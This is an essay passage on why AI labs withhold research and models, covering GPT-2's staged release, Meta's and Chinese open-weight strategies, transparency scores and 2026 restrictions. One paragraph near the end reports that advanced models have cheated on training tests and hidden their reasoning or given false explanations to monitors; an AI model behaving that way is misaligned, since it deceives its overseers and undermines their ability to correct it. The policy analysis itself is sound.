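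Google tightened its rules at about the same time. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post report that May. Until then, Dean had encouraged researchers to publish freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported that the lab could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One of the scientists could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

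In *AI researchers' challenges*, written for Interconnects around 2023, the researcher Nathan Lambert compared the loss of Google DeepMind from conferences to the loss of MIT and Stanford. He had heard that Google was absorbing projects close to the transformer into Gemini and leaving more distant research alone. Researchers used to trust an idea once several groups had found it independently, and with fewer groups publishing, the field was losing that check. However, people inside the closed labs estimated that their ideas took anywhere from no time at all to 18 months to reach everyone else.

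Researchers who stayed at these companies lost some of the freedom to publish that LeCun had used to recruit people, but the companies could now compensate them with money. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Most of that was for scarce skills, but it would also make up for a few unpublished papers for all but the most devoted researchers.

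### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures the change. Its team at Stanford and other universities checks which of 100 pieces of information each company discloses about its main model, from data sources to how people use the product.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
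| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages don't show a steady decline. Much of the 2024 rise came from the team asking companies to submit reports, in which they revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 points on average. In 2025, the index had harder questions and new companies, and the share of developers that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

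Individual companies' scores are more telling, although the harder questions affected them too. Between 2024 and 2025 Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had been the two most open but were the two least open by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. Even AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that was one of the top scorers, revealed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

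IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Like the other top scorers, it sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying. So a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, at least if it isn't trying to build the most capable model.

Some disclosure has moved out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly report in private under voluntary commitments and new laws. This may give regulators more information but leave other researchers with less.

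### Meta closes and reopens

Among the large American companies, Meta kept releasing the weights of its best models the longest. It published its first Llama model in February 2023. In July 2024 Zuckerberg explained that Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't make its money selling access to models, so giving them away did it little harm. Releasing them could even help Meta avoid depending on a competitor's model.

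Meta's policy began to change after developers found Llama 4 disappointing in April 2025. That June the company invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly because of the risks of very capable AI. In November LeCun told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2025).

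On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's team, and kept it closed. Only Meta's own products and a few partners could use it, and Fortune (2026) considered this even more restrictive than rivals' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought the real reason was commercial, since Meta was trying to catch up and didn't want to hand its improvements to the companies ahead of it. Investors seemed pleased with the new model, as Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

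Four months later Meta changed direction again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against leaving advanced AI to a few companies or governments (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He also defended distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", a principle that helps companies that are behind more than those that are ahead.

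Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reported that Zuckerberg also wanted lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. On 15 October Meta released the 816 billion weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains how to run the model on two desktop computers but not how Meta trained it. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but has commercial limits.

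The timing of Meta's decisions matches its business needs better than any change in the risks, though Zuckerberg's reasons for openness may be sincere. Meta kept its best model closed when it hoped the model would help it catch up with the leaders, then opened a version six months later, when Chinese companies were attracting developers with free models. Risk played some part in what Meta released, since it ran safety tests before the October release and reported that the model met its thresholds.

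### Why Chinese companies give models away

Most of the strongest open models now come from China. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of an investment fund, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. The method was fairly simple. The model tried many answers to mathematics and programming problems, a program checked which were right, and training made answers like the right ones more likely. OpenAI had sold a similar kind of model since September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked. DeepSeek's paper let other groups build their own reasoning models within weeks, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025.

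DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a closed model offers only a temporary lead in a fast-moving field and that a company's lasting advantage is its team. He said publishing earns respect and attracts talented people, as Facebook had found in 2013.

Other motives are easy to guess. Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to servers in China, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so it helps them if other firms do the computing for foreign users. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, also sells cloud computing, so it gains when customers build on its models, as Google hoped to with TensorFlow. A company that few foreign customers have heard of may also need to give its models away before anyone will try them.

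By these measures the strategy has worked. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models, and its customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the ranking is weak evidence of what ordinary chatbot users choose. Mozilla also reports that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models on one broad index were closed and the next four were open. We would expect this pattern if leading companies protect what they sell and challengers use free models to win customers from them.

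Chinese developers still publish some of their methods in 2026. In January DeepSeek posted a paper and code for Engram, a component that lets a model look up stored information instead of recomputing it. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, Chinese or otherwise, included enough information about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. On the 2025 transparency index DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, below Anthropic and Google, which don't release their main models' weights. Alibaba has also offered some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max of September 2025, only as paid services. If Chinese companies take the lead, they may well become less open.

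American companies have responded to the competition. Soon after R1 appeared, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In August 2025, the company released the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its best models closed.

### How much of the secrecy is about safety?

Companies usually cite both safety and competition as reasons for withholding research, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so their statements don't show which matters more. What they withhold suggests that competition does. A company worried mainly about criminals and terrorists would hide what such people could use and publish the rest. But companies say little about how people use their products, and in the 2025 index Amazon, Google and OpenAI didn't disclose even basic facts about their main models, such as size and general design. A rival could use a model's size to estimate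 costs, while a terrorist could do very little with it.

Secrecy about training data also protects companies from lawsuits, a motive that has nothing to do with safety and little to do with competitors. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for copying their work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case in 2025. A company that lists its sources gives evidence to future plaintiffs.

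The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Google restricted papers within months of ChatGPT's success, and the restrictions it later placed on DeepMind covered generative AI, which it was selling. It did not restrict its biology research in a comparable way, although biology is one of the areas where experts worry most about misuse. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021. But it held back longer on AlphaFold 3, which its sister company was using to develop drugs. It released that version's code and weights for academic use in November 2024, after scientists complained that the original paper had come without them.

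There is also real evidence that companies withheld work for safety reasons. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to protect. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, which probably cost the company a great deal. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. This rule also suits a company with competitors, but Anthropic has freely published other research that rivals can use, such as its studies of how models work internally.

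Safety is most convincing as a reason for keeping weights private, since anyone who has them can train away a model's refusals. By 2025 several companies had reported that they needed safeguards to reduce their models' biological risks to a level they considered acceptable for release. Such safeguards are much easier to maintain on a company's own servers. Safety is a weaker reason for keeping methods secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, point out that computer security experts accept secrecy as an extra layer of protection but distrust any system that depends on it. They also observe that AI companies are largely absent from the many groups calling for more transparency.

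The work that companies still publish also fits the commercial explanation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them the next day over an error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians could read and check hundreds of new results, many with proofs that a computer can verify, but OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. Google's researchers published their method in 2017 and let others find out what it could do, whereas OpenAI now publishes results that advertise its method while keeping the method itself secret.

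## What happened when AI researchers tried to hold work back?

Companies closed most of their research for commercial reasons, but some researchers had begun arguing earlier for withholding work that could do harm. In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described attacks they thought plausible within five years, such as automated scam emails tailored to each victim, swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and propaganda aimed at particular groups.

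*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors, urged researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to work on. It was more tentative about publication. It proposed exploring risk checks before publication and central access licensing, which lets people use a system without receiving a copy. It asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, but left the question open. It also identified a large obstacle to holding work back, since other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks.

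Two of the authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and promised to share more research on safety, policy and standards. Shevlane found that no other prominent lab was making this argument in public at the time. That August, Clark admitted that selective openness would set research back, but thought that refusing to slow down was like "saying scientific progress is more important than societal stability", according to Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018).

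Nobody had yet withheld anything. One of the 26 authors, who also worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a fairly coherent news story that included an invented biologist. OpenAI published a paper, the smallest of four versions of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the data. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

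OpenAI said it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, abuse and impersonations. Staff described other motives in interviews with Shevlane. Colleagues who tried the model in 2018 said things like "don't release this before the midterms", referring to the US elections that November. Staff also wanted to set an example, since they expected much more dangerous models within a few years and thought the field would need practice in handling them. And they wanted to draw attention to the risks before Google released something similar, because in January 2019 they had read a Google blog post that listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system.

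In May OpenAI announced that it would release the larger versions one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Weights | Released with it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text | Not reported |
| May | Medium | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions | 6.07 |
| August | Large | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models with researchers | 6.72 |
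| November | Full | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

The February announcement was the first known case of a major research group citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Many machine learning researchers were angry. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the complaints of academics who work on language: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI was hiding it to get media attention. OpenAI had added to this suspicion by letting a few journalists try the full model first. The digital rights group EFF complained about the resulting headlines, such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

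Academics also objected that well-funded labs leave the rest of the field worse off when they keep results to themselves. In a Verge article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, said that withholding research had "put academics at a big disadvantage".

Whittlestone and Ovadya traced such disputes to different beliefs about how large the risk is, whether withholding research reduces it and what future systems will require. The two sides of the GPT-2 dispute were often answering different questions. Anandkumar told Axios that the risks were still very far away. Sam Bowman of New York University doubted that withholding would work, and thought it slowed researchers down without any real long-term benefit to safety. OpenAI's staff could have agreed with much of this and still wanted to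 withhold GPT-2, because they were largely thinking about later models.

### What OpenAI learned from the delay

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger versions of GPT-2 on strict terms, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block the paper, but only on safety grounds. In effect, a private lab had set up prepublication review, in which an authority sees a paper before it appears and may ask for changes.

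At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. They had it continue a New York Times story about North Korea from its opening. They showed the real story and GPT-2's versions to separate groups of 125 people each, according to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In one group, 72% found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real one, OpenAI reported in August. The researchers had picked the most readable of many attempts, so the study measured what a propagandist could achieve by selecting GPT-2's output in the same way.

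A second study replaced this hand-picking with a script that removed obviously broken text. The scores in the table come from that study. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away and believed the story anyway.

OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. But the medium and large versions had differed by 0.65 points, and the large version was already public by November. A weakness of staged release is that each version can look like a minor change from the previous one, even if the total change is substantial.

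OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A better detector, based on Facebook's RoBERTa language model, was right about 95% of the time.

Even a detector that is 95% accurate works poorly when people wrote most of the text. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five of every six posts it flags. OpenAI thought a usable system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Attackers could also make detection harder by training the model further on their own material. When OpenAI did this with Amazon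 reviews, accuracy fell to 76%.

A terrorism research group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could generate fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI watched online forums for people planning to misuse the model. It found some talk but no working code, and the people talking seemed to understand little about machine learning. The talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted it, so OpenAI's own warning may have attracted some of the people it was worried about. The researchers conceded that they couldn't see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

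This lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. The large version was nearly as convincing as the full one and anyone could download it from August, yet OpenAI found no campaign using it. More likely, GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to propagandists. The worry made more sense for later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its products to write posts and comments, although few real people seemed to pay attention.

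### Who copied GPT-2, and who refused to publish

OpenAI had published enough for others to rebuild GPT-2, and the computing was fairly cheap. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt it.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, in only about two months. In their tests, people trusted its propaganda more than human-written propaganda. They announced it in late May and at first kept the largest version off the internet, as OpenAI had. But they published the training code, and the lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent the weights to researchers who asked by email, after Googling their names. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence ready when attackers built their own. The largest version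 of Grover went online in September.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. He spent about 200 hours on the project and had never used the necessary tools. Google gave him free computing that he valued at about $43,000. Leahy thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the secrecy had made copying the model seem "much cooler" to him.

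Jack Clark and some colleagues called Leahy the next day and explained how propagandists might use the model. Leahy was only partly persuaded, and he then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of superhuman AI. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that labs would one day need time to make much more powerful systems safe, and that this was an early chance to make caution normal. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

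Two master's students at Brown University put a full-size copy of GPT-2 online on 22 August. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators with technical questions and received no reply. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that many others could make such a copy, since the two students had no experience with language models. They also argued that language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. The copy cost about $50,000 in computing, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have made it for under $10,000. On standard tests it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions.

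In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. The company asked users not to promote violence or hate, and acknowledged that this request was not legally binding.

All these projects ran on Google's computers. Google wanted researchers to use its AI chips instead of Nvidia's, and a well-known model that ran most easily on Google's chips was good advertising for them. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Nvidia responded by publishing code for training even larger models on its own chips, but kept the weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model private.

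Other companies cooperated. Hugging Face, which normally publishes nearly everything, waited for OpenAI, partly because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated but waited out of respect for its colleagues. In 2020 Google and Microsoft kept some of their own language models private, citing safety or fearing bad publicity. Shevlane argues that companies could do this more easily than universities because they have managers, lawyers and internal reviewers who can stop a release. The same power can also suppress criticism. In 2020 Google's reviewers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models by its researcher Timnit Gebru, who left the company in the dispute that followed.

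OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had influenced the decision, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the copies had made withholding the model pointless. Shevlane calls the episode a partial success that kept comparable models away from malicious users for about four to seven months. It also made companies think harder about releases, which had been part of the aim.

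Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy could no longer protect a system they had already described, since a determined group could rebuild it. They had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying it, and they recommended that labs talk to one another before publishing.

### Rules for the whole field

One student or one company could undo everyone else's restraint, so some researchers wanted common rules. Conferences were an obvious place for them because careers in machine learning depend on conference papers. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers make authors discuss the harms of their work, since authors routinely mentioned only the benefits. NeurIPS adopted the idea for its 2020 conference and asked every author for a "broader impact statement".

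The organisers were also responding to complaints about papers from the year before, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Reviewers could now refer a paper to ethics experts. They referred 13 of more than 9,000 submissions, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds.

Authors complied without much enthusiasm. A study by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, which Shevlane cites, found that about 90% discussed the impact of their work instead of declaring that the question didn't apply. The average statement was seven sentences long, and a paper couldn't be rejected for a bad one. One researcher told Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, who surveyed authors that year, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the exercise made them think.

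In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible harms such as disinformation and surveillance. The conference also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who could now look at any paper. The organisers described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that their authors made changes.

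Shevlane argues that the rules governed how researchers wrote about risk but did little to stop dangerous work from spreading. One reason is that harm often comes from many small advances, so a reviewer can rarely blame a single paper. Reviews also often came too late, because the papers were already available as preprints. The practice of writing about risk has lasted and spread to other large conferences, probably because it takes so little effort.

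The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, tried to get agreement outside the conferences. In March 2019 it helped host a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether company reviews should check for malicious uses before publication, but they didn't agree. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, the project that followed, looked to computer security for precedents but warned that AI might need its own solutions.

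The project issued six recommendations in May 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work openly, managers to look for harms early in a project and praise staff who find them, and conferences to review risks separately from scientific merit. It did not say which results researchers should withhold. The companies had sought a common position for two years, and these recommendations were about as much as they could all accept.

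*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by researchers at Stanford, suggested a neutral "staged release board" that would consider individual models and choose which outsiders got early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would cut them off, as OpenAI could have done to its GPT-2 partners.

In May 2022 Percy Liang and three Stanford colleagues developed this into a proposal for a review board. A researcher would apply for access to a model and explain the purpose and the risks. The board would make a recommendation, and the developer would decide. The leading developers didn't adopt the proposal. They would have shared control over their models with outsiders and got little in return, while developers who wanted to publish everything could have ignored the board.

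### Keeping research private by policy

Two organisations decided to keep some kinds of research private without waiting for the rest of the field. In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that a better understanding of AI might help others build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. It also thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to share.

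MIRI's work stayed secret, but it's hard to say what the secrecy protected. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the main research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't check the work or learn from its mistakes. A small group that relies on donations can also withhold research more easily than a university researcher who needs papers to get a job.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, applied a narrower version of the policy that covered only methods for making models more capable. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, because competitors could learn from a demonstration what was possible. This was part of the reason it held back the first version of Claude in 2022.

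That restraint ended within a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. By then, keeping Claude private would have done little to slow anyone else, and Anthropic needed income to train its next models. It has kept its policy on methods, which costs it much less than withholding Claude would.

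### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

Some developers found it very hard to share a model's weights with researchers while keeping them from everyone else. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability had planned to publish them anyway, so the leak only shortened its time for safety checks.

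Meta lost more control over its first Llama model, LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy, and Meta would review each application and forbid commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing them directly between computers.

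By mid-March a programmer had got the smallest version of Meta's first Llama model running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise the release and its weak protections. In July Meta loosened its restrictions instead, publishing Llama 2 for anyone to download and letting most companies use it commercially.

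OpenAI had faced the same risk of leaks on a smaller scale. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and OpenAI accepted only four. Meta gave its model's weights to far more people, any of whom could make a perfect copy in an afternoon. A licence might deter a university or a company from sharing the weights, but it would not deter an anonymous 4chan user.

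### Models withheld in 2026

By 2026 companies were withholding models that could do much more damage than GPT-2. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and others responsible for important software. The model was very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted them repaired before attackers had a similar model. The "responsible disclosure" that OpenAI had borrowed in 2019 made practical sense here, because software makers can fix a flaw after a private warning. There was no comparable way to stop readers believing fake news, which had been the
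 worry with GPT-2.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, announced a broader restriction in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would not make any new frontier model generally available until it had better filters against misuse. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic is not withdrawing the models it already sells.

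Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the arguments inside the companies. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and even whether to train new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

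In 2019 OpenAI feared people would misuse GPT-2, which ran only when someone typed a prompt. The staff who spoke to Mills also fear the models themselves. Models have learned to cheat on the tests used in their training, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give false explanations to the people monitoring them. Withholding such a model from the public removes only part of the danger, since its developer still runs it. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

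Internal use would also widen the gap between the companies and everyone else, which Anandkumar complained about in 2019. Anthropic and OpenAI have already used unreleased models to prove mathematical theorems when outsiders had no comparable tools. It's too early to say whether Anthropic's pause will last, but Claude's first year suggests that much depends on what competitors release.

### Why models have been easier to withhold than ideas

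OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 out of reach for about six months, but it kept GPT-3, which it described in a paper in May 2020, out of reach for much longer. The first language model of that size that anyone could download was BLOOM, released in July 2022 by BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers. OpenAI had explained the main ideas behind both models, but GPT-3 stayed out of reach longer mainly because training it took far more computing and so cost more.

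Leahy's later career shows how much the cost of computing mattered. He was the student who had agreed not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and in 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. The volunteers wanted to publish and knew roughly how to build the model, but they depended on donated computing. By February 2022 their largest model was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

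Ideas are harder to contain because researchers take them to new employers and discuss them with friends, and other groups are usually working on similar problems. A company also reveals part of an idea when it shows the result. OpenAI didn't explain in detail how it had trained its first reasoning model, but everyone could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek soon published a method of its own. Some ideas are also simple enough to pass on in a sentence, such as GPT-2's main lesson that a bigger model trained on more text writes better.

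A company can keep a model's weights private and still sell access to the model, but researchers who withhold an idea usually lose the credit for it. Companies have therefore protected their weights even when they weren't especially worried about safety. MIRI and Anthropic also kept some ideas private. They could reward their staff in ways other than public credit, but they couldn't stop other groups from making the same discoveries.

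Withholding a model keeps it out of others' hands only while few of them can afford to train one like it. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a slightly better model in about three hours for $73, according to figures relayed by Willison (2026). The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year because of better methods and software as well as faster chips. Researchers had published many of those improvements openly, which made it cheaper for others to rebuild GPT-2, the model OpenAI had once withheld.

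## When does withholding research reduce harm?

Withholding a result prevents harm if the people who would misuse it can't get it elsewhere, or if the delay gives others time to prepare. But it also keeps the result from defenders and prevents outsiders from checking the work. In the argument over GPT-2, OpenAI borrowed the idea of a delay from computer security, while its critics drew on the same field to argue that attackers will find out anyway, so everyone is safer if the information is public.

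In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether lessons about software flaws carry over to AI. They compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

### What attackers and defenders gain from a paper

A paper gives attackers nothing new if they would have discovered its contents themselves or heard about them from other attackers. Researchers often also argue that their own paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every group used it, everything would be published. They want each researcher to ask what decision he or she would like the whole field to make. That's a good way to design a norm, but it doesn't help a single lab whose rivals ignore the norm.

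For withholding to reduce harm, attackers must also be able to use what they would have read. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useful only to people with money, equipment and training. Even defensive research can help attackers, because knowing how a detector works helps them evade it.

Defenders gain most when a paper tells them something they wouldn't have worked out alone, such as one hidden flaw among thousands. They then have to find a fix and get it to everyone at risk, which is easier for a company repairing its own website than for building owners who must each replace their locks. Sometimes the knowledge hardly helps defenders at all. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build shelters against a nuclear attack.

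A software flaw and a text generator come out very differently:

| Question | Flaw in common software | Program that writes convincing text |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments would, but most fraudsters wouldn't |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone publishes the attack code | Easily with the weights, but a paper alone leaves them needing engineers and computing |
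| Does it tell defenders anything new? | Often, because they didn't know about that flaw | Less often, because the danger is obvious and big platforms employ AI researchers |
| Is there a fix? | Usually within weeks, and it removes the flaw | Only in part, because detectors make mistakes |
| Does the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people have to change how they read |

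Computer security researchers have a good case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. The case for publishing a text generator is weaker at nearly every step.

### Why AI gains less security from openness

Shevlane and Dafoe think the main difference between AI and software vulnerabilities is that AI imitates people. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice, for example, exploited the habit of recognising colleagues by how they sound. No software update can remove this habit, and few people would want to lose it, because it is useful. Some researchers proposed warning the public about fake text, but readers who learn to distrust everything also stop believing things that are true.

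Detecting machine-generated fakes gives only limited protection, because attackers with a copy of the detector could discard the fakes it recognises most easily. When the researchers who built Grover, a fake-news generator, filtered its articles this way with its own detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. A phone company that wanted to catch fake voices would also have to monitor its customers' calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

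Publishing research on fake text may also help attackers more than defenders. Facebook has the money and researchers to make most of the useful discoveries on its own, while a small group of fraudsters does not. Governments that spread propaganda may not need the published research either, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers.

In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, arms races or the ordinary benefits of science, so a paper that slightly helps criminals could still be well worth publishing.

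The comparison has changed since 2020 because models such as Claude Mythos Preview find software flaws, which defenders can repair if they get the model before attackers do. How much delaying wider release helps defenders depends on how long the delay lasts.

### How long does a secret last?

Suppose, as an illustration, that *n* groups are working on a problem and each would solve it at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or once in five years. If one more group has already found the answer and keeps quiet, then

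expected life of the secret = 1 ÷ (0.2 × n) years

With 50 groups, the secret lasts about five weeks on average, and with two it lasts 2.5 years. Individual cases vary a lot. With two groups, the secret has about a 14% chance of lasting at least five years.

This assumes that the groups work independently and at a steady rate, don't know that anyone has succeeded, and end the secret as soon as they find the answer. Real groups copy one another, which can make the secret last longer or end sooner. If fifty groups all follow the same fashion, they tend to overlook the same things. They might then find the answer only as fast as five independent groups would, and the secret would last a year.

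When a lab shows what it has achieved, its method stays secret for less time, because rivals know the result is possible and try to copy it. Runners had long failed to run a mile in under four minutes, but others soon did it after the first one succeeded. If seeing a rival's success raised each of our two groups' rate of discovery from 0.2 to 1 a year, the secret would last an average of six months instead of 2.5 years.

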